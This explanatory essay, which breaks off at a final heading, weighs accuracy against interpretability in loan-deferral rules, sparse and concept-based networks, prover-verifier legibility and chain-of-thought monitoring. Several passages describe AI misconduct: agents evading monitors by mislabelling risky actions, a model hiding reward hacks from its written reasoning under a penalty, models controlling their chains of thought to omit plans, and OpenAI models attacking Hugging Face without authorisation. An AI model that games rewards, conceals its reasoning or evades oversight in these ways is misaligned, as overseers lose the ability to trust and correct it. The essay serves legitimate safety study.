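In his 2017 survey, Richard Mallah suggested giving more explanation where risk and uncertainty are high. Hybrid models usually give less explanation where uncertainty is high, because the interpretable part handles the cases that are easy for it. The related field of learning to defer tends to divide cases in the same way. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) describes a demand for systems that handle easy inputs with a small model and send only the hard ones to a larger model.

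This makes sense because interpretability adds the most to the cost of decisions in hard cases. In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of donor kidney allocation, interpretable rules settled 93.5% of cases, and the average cost of a decision was 9.1% higher than with boosted trees. The difficult kidneys, which only one model certified, made up 14.2% of the total but about two-thirds of the extra cost, so each added, on average, roughly 12 times as much cost as an easier kidney.

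Risk differs from difficulty, since an easy decision can still have serious consequences. In the loan example, the rules are as accurate as the black box on the easy cases, so the bank should explain those decisions whatever the stakes. It still has to choose a model for the hard 40%. Suppose a larger readable model could decide them with an error of 20%, compared with 15.5% for the black box.

A bank that wanted to follow Mallah could put a price on each unexplained decision and raise it with the stakes. Let p be that price, h the cost of a mistake in this case, s the readable model's chance of a mistake and b the black box's. The readable model decides if

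p > h × (s − b)

*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) uses a rule of the same form for consulting an outside expert, whose fee can vary from case to case. The system should consult the expert when the expected reduction in its loss exceeds the fee. Here, the black box takes the place of the expert.

On a small loan where a mistake costs $2,000, the black box saves an average of 4.5% of that, or $90. On a large loan where a mistake costs $50,000, it saves an average of $2,250. If the bank sets p at $50 for the small loan and $1,000 for the large one, the black box still decides both, because p rises 20-fold while the cost of a mistake rises 25-fold. If p were always a fixed percentage of h, the stakes would make no difference to which model decides. To get more explanation when more is at risk, p has to rise faster than h. If the bank set p at $3,000 for the large loan, the readable model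 would decide it.

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 applicants are hard cases applying for large loans. Giving them to the readable model raises coverage from 60% to 70% and adds 4.5 mistakes, so the overall error rate rises from 11% to 11.45%. An operator who looked only at the error rate would underestimate the policy's cost, because 4.5 mistakes on large loans cost $225,000, while the same number on small loans would cost $9,000.

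Human review can justify using the readable model even when the cost of its extra errors rises this fast. Suppose loan officers catch 40% of the readable model's mistakes on hard cases and none of the black box's. The readable model's error after review is then 12%, 3.5 points below the black box's. This saves an average of $70 on a small loan and $1,750 on a large one. If a review costs $100 regardless of loan size, the bank should use the black box for small loans and the readable model with review for large ones. But if officers catch fewer than 22.5% of the readable model's mistakes, the black box still makes fewer mistakes, and the bank would need another reason to prefer the readable model, such as giving applicants an explanation they can use to appeal.

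### What the rule needs to know

The bank can apply this rule only if its estimates of s and b are calibrated, meaning that about 20% of the cases with an estimated 20% chance of a mistake turn out to be mistakes. Heile and colleagues describe one way this can fail. An overfitted black box looks best on the training cases it has fitted too closely, and the hybrid defers those cases because a simple model can't match that performance. In their tests, the black box's error on deferred cases was sometimes more than ten times the simple model's error on the rest. Part of the difference arises because deferred cases are harder, but overfitting can also distort the estimates the rule uses. If the black box's error on hard cases appeared to be 5% instead of 15.5%, the black box would decide every large loan unless the price was above $7,500.

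Heile and colleagues reduce the problem by also training the black box on cases close to the deferred ones. The bank could instead estimate both errors on new applicants, but it would need many of them. If the two models disagree about 20 of 100 large, hard loans, the difference in their number of mistakes has a standard error of about 4.5, as large as the gap the bank is trying to measure.

The rule also needs an estimate of the stakes. Researchers have studied deferral with costs that vary by case for years, but according to *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025), their analyses generally assume the cost information is available. A bank knows how much it could lose on a loan but much less about how a refusal would affect the applicant. Someone who can't borrow $500 to repair a car might lose their job, yet an estimate based on the size of the loan would treat that decision as unimportant.

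If "operator expectations" means that surprising decisions need more explanation, the bank also needs a model of what its officers expect. It could use tree B, whose five rules the officers know, and treat any disagreement between B and the black box as a surprise. B has an error of 15% and the black box 11%, so they disagree about at least 4% of applicants and at most 26%. If the bank used B's decision in these cases, it would end up with B's decision for every applicant, and B's 15% error, because the two models agree on the rest. So a surprising decision has to go to a person, or the black box has to come with its own explanation.

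### A system that judges its own risk

The main objection to varying the point is that a system's estimate of its own risk would then determine how closely people examine it. This is a problem even if the system is just an overconfident classifier. Suppose a model assigns 99% confidence to each of 500 decisions, but only 90% of them are correct. A rule that skips explanations when confidence is high would miss 50 mistakes instead of the expected five.

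The problem is worse when training rewards the system for avoiding scrutiny, as it does with the novel-writing system. Training will then favour low estimates of risk, and the errors will be concentrated in the cases that most need an explanation.

The operator can address this by setting the triggers outside the black box. A bank might require an explanation for every refusal and every loan above $50,000, whatever the model's confidence. Hybrids already work partly this way. Schwartz and colleagues point out that the interpretable part determines when to defer, so that decision is readable too. An auditor can check the triggers in advance, and the black box can't change them when a case arrives.

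*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies fixed triggers to AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps. Its monitor learns short rules from past runs, such as one that fires when an agent repeats an earlier action and the tool it is using fails. The rules then stay fixed. During a new run, the monitor adds up the evidence and intervenes once the total passes a set threshold. In a test on a small coding agent, the monitor cut the text the agent processed and produced by 34%, but it intervened in 13.64% of the runs that didn't need it. This shows that a readable trigger outside the system can be useful, although the test was about stopping runs that were likely to fail, and the agent had no reason to evade the monitor.

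Outside triggers don't fully remove the system's influence. In Post-Black-Box training, the black box's results on past cases help determine which future cases it gets, so overfitting can still lead to it getting cases it shouldn't. If a trigger relies on an agent's log of its own actions, the agent could avoid the trigger by describing a risky action as routine. The operator should therefore base triggers on facts from another source, such as the loan amount in the bank's own records. The system's estimate of its own risk can still be useful if it can only add scrutiny. A high estimate would then prompt an explanation that the fixed triggers hadn't required, but a low one wouldn't remove any requirement they had set.

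Even good triggers will miss kinds of risk that nobody thought of, so the operator could also examine a random sample of the remaining cases. If the system misbehaves in 100 of those cases, a 5% sample has a 99.4% chance of including at least one of them, but if it misbehaves only once, the chance is 5%. The examiner also has to recognise the misbehaviour, which the overseer of the copied novel couldn't do.

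## Neural networks built to be readable

A hybrid model doesn't make its black box any easier to understand, and a language model may have no easy cases that a rule list could handle. Some researchers have therefore tried to train neural networks whose internal computations people can follow. A network's weights set how strongly its parts affect one another. An activation is a part's value for a particular input. A circuit is a set of parts and connections that together perform one task, such as choosing the right closing bracket in a line of code.

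### Setting most weights to zero

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram et al., 2025) describes language models trained at OpenAI in which nearly all the weights are exactly zero. A zero weight is a missing connection, so each neuron has only a few connections. This discourages the network from spreading one concept over many neurons.

The models are transformers, the standard design for language models, trained to predict the next token (a word or fragment of one) in Python code. After each training step, the program keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each part of the network and sets the rest to zero. It starts by keeping every weight and lowers the number it keeps over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

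Gao and colleagues measure capability by the model's loss on ordinary code. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so lower is better.

To measure interpretability, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations. In one, it has to close a piece of quoted text with a single or double quotation mark, whichever opened it. For each task, a second program looks for the smallest part of the network that can still do it. It gives every node, such as a neuron, an on-off switch. Switching a node off freezes its activation at its average value, so the node carries no information about the current input. The program sets the switches to minimise

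task loss + k × (number of nodes left on)

This is a weighted sum, like the penalty on leaves for decision trees. The program then adjusts the number of nodes until the task loss is 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. The circuit's size is its number of edges, the nonzero weights that connect the remaining nodes. The interpretability score is the geometric mean of circuit size over the 20 tasks, and a lower score is better.

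The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron is active on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head, a component that copies information between tokens, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the place where the quotation must close.

Gao and colleagues worked out three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. One circuit determines whether a list of numbers needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, so a very long list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes. Very long lists did cause mistakes, even in the full network, and they also did so in ordinary models of similar capability. A correct prediction about new inputs is better evidence of understanding than a low edge count.

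### The frontier and its price

The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary (dense) model with the same loss on ordinary code. When Gao and colleagues kept the total number of weights fixed and set more of them to zero, circuits shrank but the loss rose, which traces out a frontier between the two. Larger models had a better frontier, with both lower loss and smaller circuits for the same number of nonzero weights, because their connections could be arranged in more ways.

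They could not keep the networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes this as a challenge.

On a chart of loss against circuit size, the sparse model dominates an ordinary model with the same loss. But the chart doesn't show that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, to train and to run, as ordinary models of similar capability. For a fixed amount of training computing, a sparse model would therefore be about as capable as an ordinary one trained with a hundredth to a thousandth of that amount. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls this "a terrible cost" but accepts it because the circuits are so clean.

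Much of this inefficiency comes from hardware. AI chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second this way, and about 60 trillion otherwise. Scattered nonzero weights don't form solid blocks, so the chip must either process the zeros too or use its slower circuitry. Gao and colleagues see considerable room for improvement, but argue that even a purpose-built chip could not handle scattered weights as efficiently as solid blocks, because it would need extra wiring to bring each weight to the right place.

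### Small circuits can be wrong

A small circuit is useful only if the full network works the same way. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment on simple English sentences. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, and the result on the third was weaker. But the search for small circuits could also find ones the original model didn't use.

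In one test, Drori searched for a circuit that would continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. No model would have learned this nonsense task from ordinary text, but the search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" took about ten nodes.

Another test used sentences with two people, in which the correct pronoun always matched the first name. In the examples used for the search, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also get the right answer by choosing the pronoun opposite to the second name's gender. When both names had the same gender, the full model still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%. Many of the circuits gave it a probability near zero, so they must have used the wrong rule.

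Drori blames the search rather than sparse training. Switching off many nodes at once can produce errors that cancel out, and the search rewards any combination that gives the right answer. Drori also set switched-off nodes to zero instead of their average, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. As with the image classifier that encoded its answer in the position of one pixel, optimising a measure of simplicity produced a simple but misleading explanation. Gao and colleagues confirmed that deleting a circuit ruins the full model's performance on the task. This shows that the circuit's parts matter, but they could still play a different role in the full model than in the isolated circuit.

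In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) test one weight at a time instead of searching for circuits. They set a weight to zero, find where in a text the model's predictions change most, and have a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They then test the rule on new text. Restoring the weight only where the rule applies should recover at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it only elsewhere should recover at most 25%.

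By this standard, 15% of the nonzero weights in a model from Gao and colleagues and 9.6% in a sparse model of Drori's were reliably interpretable, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Sparse training therefore seems to make networks more readable, however one searches for circuits. But most nonzero weights failed the test, including about three quarters of those with a large effect on predictions.

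### Cheaper kinds of sparsity

An operator can avoid training from scratch by making only part of an existing model sparse. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, do this for attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. They use the constraint method, minimising the number of attention links while keeping the model's loss below a limit. The program increases the pressure to remove links when the loss is below the limit and reduces it when the loss is above.

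For OLMo, a model with seven billion parameters, the original loss was 2.25 and the limit was 2.29. A rise of 0.04 means that the model gives the correct next token about 4% less probability. The finished model used only 0.44% of its attention links, and the circuits that Draye and colleagues examined had up to 100 times fewer connections. However, the method leaves the rest of the network dense, so it is easier to see which tokens exchange information than to see what the network does with that information.

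In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limit activations instead of weights. In their five-layer model, trained on children's stories, only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each layer can be active at a time. They tested readability by having a language model describe when a neuron is active and then use the description to predict its activity on new text. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for an ordinary model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. The sparse model needed eight times as many of these neurons as the ordinary one to reach that loss.

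### Naming the concepts first

Circuits made of readable neurons still have to be interpreted after training. Concept bottleneck models, which appeared earlier in a study where participants corrected a model's concepts, come with labels from the start. Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020. The network predicts named concepts c from an input x, and then the answer y from those concepts alone:

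x → c → y

A bank could use this design on applicants' letters. The network might score each letter for "stable employment" and "recent illness", then add up the weighted scores to predict repayment. To train it, the bank would need each letter labeled with the correct concepts and the outcome of the loan.

This is harder for a language model, because no fixed list of concepts covers everything it might write. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, present Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs that gets around this by using more than named concepts. Just before it predicts a token, the model splits its internal state into three parts:

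state = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

An automated system labelled the training text with more than 33,000 named concepts. The model learns three times as many unnamed concepts on its own, and the remainder holds whatever neither group captures. For each token, the model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts. The last step only adds up contributions, so anyone can calculate exactly how much each concept raised or lowered a token's score.

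Concepts account for 87.6% of the total size of these contributions, but that figure includes the unnamed concepts. The developers could have raised it to 100% by removing the remainder, but they kept the remainder because the model performed noticeably worse without it. The trade-off between accuracy and interpretability therefore also exists within the model.

The calculation also shows only how concepts led to a token, not how the model determined which concepts were present. An ordinary transformer with billions of weights performs that earlier step. Steerling-8B is much more capable than the weight-sparse models partly because much less of its computation is readable.

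### What the concepts cost

To measure how much the concept layer reduces accuracy, Madsen and colleagues trained two kinds of language model with and without it, using amounts of compute that spanned a 1,000-fold range. They found a small gap in loss that did not grow with scale. The layer burdens the smallest models most, since it makes up about 89% of a model with ten million parameters but only 4% of Steerling-8B.

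These matched models were much smaller than Steerling-8B. The table compares Steerling-8B itself with other organisations' models, most of them from 2023 or 2024, and gives average scores on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The computing figures are from Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a shorter account of the same work.

| Model | Training compute (Steerling-8B = 1) | Average score |
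|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 |

Steerling-8B beat two models that used twice as much computing, which suggests that the concept layer doesn't reduce accuracy much. But it scored ten points below LLaDA, which is probably the closest comparison, since both models write by filling in blanks rather than strictly from left to right. The models also learned from different data, so we can't tell from the table how much of any gap is due to the concepts. Madsen and colleagues attribute some early weaknesses to other causes, such as too little mathematics and code in the training text. Comparing Steerling-8B with a version trained in the same way without concepts would isolate their effect, but would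 take about as much computing as training the model again.

### When a concept score carries more than its name

Concept bottleneck models have a weakness called leakage, in which a concept's score carries information beyond the concept it is named for. Suppose the bank's network gives every applicant with a steady job a score above 0.5 for "stable employment". It could still give 0.9 to most of them and 0.6 to those whose letters mention gambling debts. The second part of the network would use the difference to predict defaults. A loan officer reading the explanation would see that all these applicants have steady jobs, but not that gambling debts affected the predictions.

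Leakage arises because training adjusts the scores both to match their labels and to help predict the answer. Rounding each score to yes or no would remove this particular code, but it would also discard real differences of degree. A pattern across many concepts could still carry hidden information.

Koh and colleagues addressed this by training the concept part separately and giving the second part the correct concepts during training, so that the final answer can't influence the scores. Steerling-8B's developers used a weaker version. At first they always replaced the model's predicted concepts with the correct ones, and later they did so half the time. They stopped in the last stage before the model learned to follow instructions, because nobody supplies correct concepts when the model is in use. Part of the training therefore still encouraged leakage.

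The published measurements don't show how much leakage resulted. Madsen and colleagues report that the model detects its labelled concepts well, but the bank's leaking score would also pass that test. A language model rated how well the words that each concept promotes match its name, and the average was 3.77 out of 5. The developers also turned concepts up, after training that included practice at this task, and the matching topic's presence in the text rose from 0.03 to 1.25 on a scale from 0 to 2. These results show that the concepts usually include what their names suggest, but they might include other things too.

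### Explaining a model without changing it

Operators who want to keep the most accurate model can leave it alone and build a readable substitute for part of it. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that approximates the activations x of an existing model as a sum of features:

x ≈ b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₙvₙ

Each v is a fixed pattern of activations that ideally corresponds to one concept, f is how strongly that pattern is present, and b is a constant. There are many features, but only a few have a nonzero f on any given input.

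The operator still deploys the original model, so its accuracy doesn't change. The trade-off is between sparsity and faithfulness. With fewer active features, the explanation is shorter, but the sum is usually a worse approximation of x. The part of x that the sum misses can still affect the model's output.

Even a good approximation may consist of the wrong features. Researchers usually can't check this, because nobody knows the true features of an ordinary model. Korznikov and colleagues could check it on their children's-story model, in which each layer's output is by design a sum of eight known patterns. They trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer and gave it the correct number of features. Its approximation error was only 3.8%, but its features matched the true patterns poorly. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average similarity was 0.465. (The closest of 8,192 random patterns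 would score about 0.24.)

A transcoder, which learns to predict a layer's output from its input rather than only summarise the output, did better, with an error of 1.0% and a similarity of 0.709. Both figures come from a very small model, and the methods may perform differently on large ones.

Sparse autoencoders may also be less necessary than many researchers assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's ordinary neurons can describe a circuit as sparsely as an autoencoder's features can. A list of features is also an incomplete explanation unless the reader knows how the features affect one another. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread points out that even perfect features could have large weights between them that do nothing useful for the model's behaviour. Gao and colleagues cite earlier work in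 which circuits made of autoencoder features had hundreds of thousands of edges.

Gao and colleagues have tried to combine the two approaches by training a weight-sparse model to imitate an ordinary one layer by layer. Small translators called bridges convert each model's activations into the other's. When the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for double quotation marks to the one for single marks and used a bridge to carry the change over to the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to close a quotation with a single mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on when to write a colon. If the method scales, an operator could keep the accurate model and study a substitute that shows the connections as well as the features.

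### Cost or principle

The readable models are far behind the strongest models of late 2026. Steerling-8B scored only 44.4% on a standard test of school-level math word problems, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has 350 times as many parameters. The weight-sparse models are even further behind, and Gao and colleagues hope to build a series of them up to the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

For concept models, the gap seems to be mostly due to training budget. Nobody has trained one with a budget close to a leading model's, and small-scale results suggest that the concept layer would add little to the cost. That forecast is uncertain, because Steerling-8B's loss was 2.72, somewhat worse than the 2.61 that Madsen and colleagues had predicted from smaller models. It is also unclear whether named concepts can describe what a much more capable model is doing, or whether such a model would rely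 more on unnamed ones.

Weight-sparse models are so expensive to train that Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to build a leading model this way. They suggest using bridges to study a large model only on a narrow set of important inputs, such as those where it might deceive someone. They also note that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. In that case, a faithful circuit would be too large for anyone to read, however easy it was to find. The circuits that people have fully worked out so far do simple things like match quotation marks, so they provide little evidence about whether complex tasks have readable circuits.

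## Language model answers written to be checked

Anyone can read what a leading language model writes, even though few people could follow its weights. An operator could therefore train the model to give answers that a person can check, without trying to make the network itself interpretable. The trade-off is then between accuracy and legibility, which is how easily a reader can follow and check a written answer or chain of reasoning.

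### What happens when only the answer counts

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues measured this trade-off at OpenAI on grade-school math problems. They started with a model from the GPT-4 family that had learned from human-written mathematics, then trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct final answers but not for its working.

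The model got more answers right, but its solutions became harder to read. They grew longer because the model solved each problem in several ways. Late in training, they were largely unintelligible even when the answer was correct.

Kirchner and colleagues measured legibility by giving human judges 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct. The judges could reliably tell which of the starting model's solutions were correct. They were slower and less accurate with the trained model's solutions, especially on problems the model often got wrong, where a check would be most useful.

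### Two provers and a verifier

Kirchner and colleagues tried to prevent this with a game with three roles. A helpful prover writes correct solutions, and a sneaky prover writes wrong solutions that look correct. A verifier, a much smaller language model, scores how likely each solution is to be right. A single language model plays both provers, and an instruction tells it which role to take.

The game is designed for completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that a prover of the same kind could write. Neural networks can only approximate these properties.

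Training alternates between two steps:

1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Its examples come from the starting model and from the provers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.
2. The provers practise on a separate set of problems, and their reward depends on the verifier's score and on whether the answer is right.

Each round starts from the original models, and only the examples carry over. The verifier in round four is therefore trained on examples of the sneaky prover's tricks from the first three rounds.

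The reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average for other attempts at the same problem. The table gives examples for the helpful prover, with invented scores.

| Solution | Score relative to average | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right and convincing | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Wrong but convincing | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Right but unconvincing | −0.3 | −1 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | −0.3 | −1 |

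For the sneaky prover, the first two rewards swap. A right answer with poor working can earn less than a wrong answer with good working. Kirchner and colleagues chose this because training worked better when convincingness came first. When correctness came first, the two provers kept writing in recognisably different styles. The researchers suspect that the verifier then learned to spot the style instead of the mistakes.

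The sneaky prover's mistakes became harder to find over the rounds. An early solution to a problem about lemonade sales rambled about the meaning of the word "lemonade". A later one worked out how two flatmates should split the cost of paint for 1,150 square feet, when a gallon covers 400 square feet and costs $50. It was neatly set out, but it gave 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. The flatmates therefore bought four gallons instead of three, and each paid $100 instead of $75.

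The method worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, perhaps because a model that small can't check the solutions at all. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier so similar to itself. They didn't tune the settings for every size, so these limits may not be fundamental.

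### The price in accuracy

In the main test, 75 people made 15,983 judgements under the 45-second limit. They became faster and more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions as the rounds went on. By the end, these solutions were as legible as the starting model's and correct much more often, so the helpful prover dominated the starting model.

The legible model did not dominate the model trained only for correct answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports 60% accuracy for the legible model and 80% for the other. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap a legibility tax.

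Whether legibility is worth the lost accuracy depends on how many mistakes readers catch, as it did for the bank's loan officers. If readers catch none of the mistakes in the illegible solutions, they must catch more than half of those in the legible ones for the legible model to leave fewer uncaught. If they catch 30% in the illegible solutions, they must catch more than 65% in the legible ones.

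An operator can't settle this from the judges' results. Kirchner and colleagues left out problems on which a prover's 128 attempts were all correct or all wrong, about a third of the total in each round, so the test covered only problems of middling difficulty for the model. Their evidence that judges got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes in later rounds is weaker. It comes from a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

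This estimate of the tax may be too high. The model had to find the answer and explain it in the same text, so any pressure to write clearly also limited how it could work out the answer. Kirchner and colleagues suggested that a second model could turn the first one's rough working into a readable proof.

### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kim and Lee tested this idea by training a solver only to get the right answer and then freezing it. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's working for a small verifier and loses reward if it changes the final answer. A sneaky translator tries to make wrong answers convincing, as in the original game.

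The models were small and old. The solver and translator were versions of Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, and the verifier had 1.5 billion.

| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, as in the 2024 method | 22.3% |

Using the translator lost one correct answer in 1,024. The single prover did far worse, but the comparison doesn't show how much of its loss came from using one text for two purposes. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the single prover couldn't reason before writing its proof, and that this could have been another main cause of the lost accuracy. A translator also increases computing costs, since the system writes every solution twice.

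Kim and Lee didn't test legibility on people. They report only that the translations became shorter and more structured. The 2026 result therefore shows that translation can preserve accuracy, but it doesn't yet show that readers benefit as much as they did in 2024.

The solver gets 43% of the problems wrong, and the translator then has to explain a wrong answer. To discourage convincing explanations of wrong answers, the reward subtracts the verifier's score instead of adding it. But an explanation that scores below its group's average gets a flat penalty of −2, and in groups of four, the size Kim and Lee used, the subtraction is always smaller than 2. A convincing explanation of a wrong answer therefore still earns more than an unconvincing one, and the operator has to rely on the verifier to tell the two apart.

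### Readable reasoning can be unfaithful

Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it keeps the solver's final answer, and 99.8% of the translations did. Faithfulness usually has a stricter meaning, that an explanation reflects what produced the output. A translator could discard the solver's method, write a textbook proof of the same answer, and still pass Kim and Lee's test.

Whether a model's written explanation matches its actual reasoning hardly matters for a math problem. A valid proof is valid however the model found the answer, and Kirchner and colleagues say that legibility does not depend on how the prover reasoned. The match matters much more for the bank. If a language model refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode and then writes a paragraph about missed payments, a loan officer can confirm that the payments were missed and still not know why the model refused. American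 lenders have to give the reasons they actually considered, so a lender that gave the applicant this explanation would also break the law.

Most current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model uses this text to reach its answer. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) compares it to jotting down the working for a hard math problem. The model can do only so much computing in one step, so it writes down an intermediate result and reads it back in the next step.

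That is some reason to think the text is faithful, but only when the model can't reach its answer without it. If a model can make a decision in a single step, it doesn't have to work through the decision in the text, and whatever it writes may justify a choice it has already made. Reinforcement learning doesn't correct this if the reward depends only on the final answer, because a correct answer then earns the same reward even if the account of the reasoning is false.

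### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Training can also make a model's written reasoning less faithful. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacks accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. A reward hack earns a high score without doing the task properly, such as a program that only stores the expected answers to its tests.

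The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Google looked back at a small run that was not part of any production model and found three changes over the course of training:

- The frequency of hacking-related terms in the reasoning fell by 61%.
- Features of the solutions that tend to go with hacking became 26% more common.
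- The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The first figure, a 61% fall, is about words rather than the number of hacks openly discussed, as a rough calculation shows. If the model used 100 hacks at the start, it mentioned about 89 of them. If hacks then grew by 26%, in line with suspicious features, there would be 126 at the end, with 80 mentioned and 46 not. Open hacks would have fallen by only about 10%, while silent hacks would have quadrupled. For open hacks to fall by 61% and the silent share to reach 36.4%, the total would have had to fall by almost half, which is hard to reconcile with the rise in suspicious features.

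So the model seems to have stopped mentioning hacking in many cases, and to have written much less about it when it still mentioned it. The 26% figure counts features rather than confirmed hacks, so the calculation is only a guide.

The rise in suspicious features may have had nothing to do with the penalty, because models often learn more reward hacks as training goes on. The change in the reasoning is easier to attribute to the penalty, because talk of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view. One small run and one comparison can't show how large the effect would be in a leading model, but the reward gives us reason to expect an effect in this direction. Leaving the hack out of the reasoning avoided the penalty just as well as not hacking, and the model kept the benefit of the hack. Dragan and Popa give the episode as an example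 of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

### Text or internal states

Developers could also give up on written reasoning and let models reason in internal states that nobody can read, which researchers call neuralese. These states can hold far more information than text. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most 17 bits, while an internal state of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can hold up to 65,536. Much of that capacity may be useless, but a model that could pass its whole state to the next step wouldn't have to put every intermediate result into words.

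Many researchers want to keep written reasoning because it has been useful. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called it a unique but fragile opportunity for safety and asked developers to consider how their design decisions would affect it. After several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face without authorisation in July 2026, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that reading the models' reasoning was one of the only ways investigators could piece together what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*).

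The choice became a public dispute in September 2026, when The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with recurrent depth. A network with recurrent depth runs some of its layers several times before it writes a token. This lets a smaller, cheaper model do more, but some of the reasoning never appears in words.

A deeper network can solve the same problem while writing fewer intermediate tokens. Suppose a network can do 60 steps of computing, each of which depends on the one before, for every token it writes. A problem that needs 600 such steps takes ten passes, so the model has to write at least nine tokens before the answer. If looping doubles the depth to 120 steps, the problem takes five passes and at least four intermediate tokens. With a depth of 600, the model could solve it without writing any intermediate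 tokens.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a 2023 model. If so, Astra would still have to write out most long chains of reasoning. Kahn reports that several critics accepted that Astra itself might be no harder to monitor, but feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read any of the reasoning. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines.

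A red line at zero and a limit of twice GPT-4's depth both use the constraint method. The red line is easier to check and harder to loosen, since a company that has accepted a factor of two may later accept three. But a limit on depth alone wouldn't keep reasoning readable, because better networks also do more with the same depth.

The evidence for this comes partly from OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which reports on two indirect measures of how well people can monitor a model through its reasoning. One is how capable the model is without written reasoning. This capability improved with some changes of architecture, but also with lower perplexity, which means better prediction of ordinary text. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that perplexity and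 capability without written reasoning are strongly correlated, and calls on all leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models.

The other measure is how well a model can control what appears in its written reasoning, since a model with good control could leave a plan out. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found little of this control in leading models. The November study found that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase it. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to have more control than any current model, but nobody knew this when it was released because the test did not exist yet. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes that reasoning will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

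The extra computing needed for readability is harder to estimate. Kahn describes the savings from recurrent depth as considerable, and Pachocki has promised more details of Astra's architecture, but outsiders can't yet quantify the trade-off. The perplexity results suggest that developers will have to give up more for readability over time in any case. A developer who wanted to keep a model dependent on written reasoning might eventually have to limit its general ability, which is a much greater sacrifice than giving up one efficient design.

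### Rewarding an informative report

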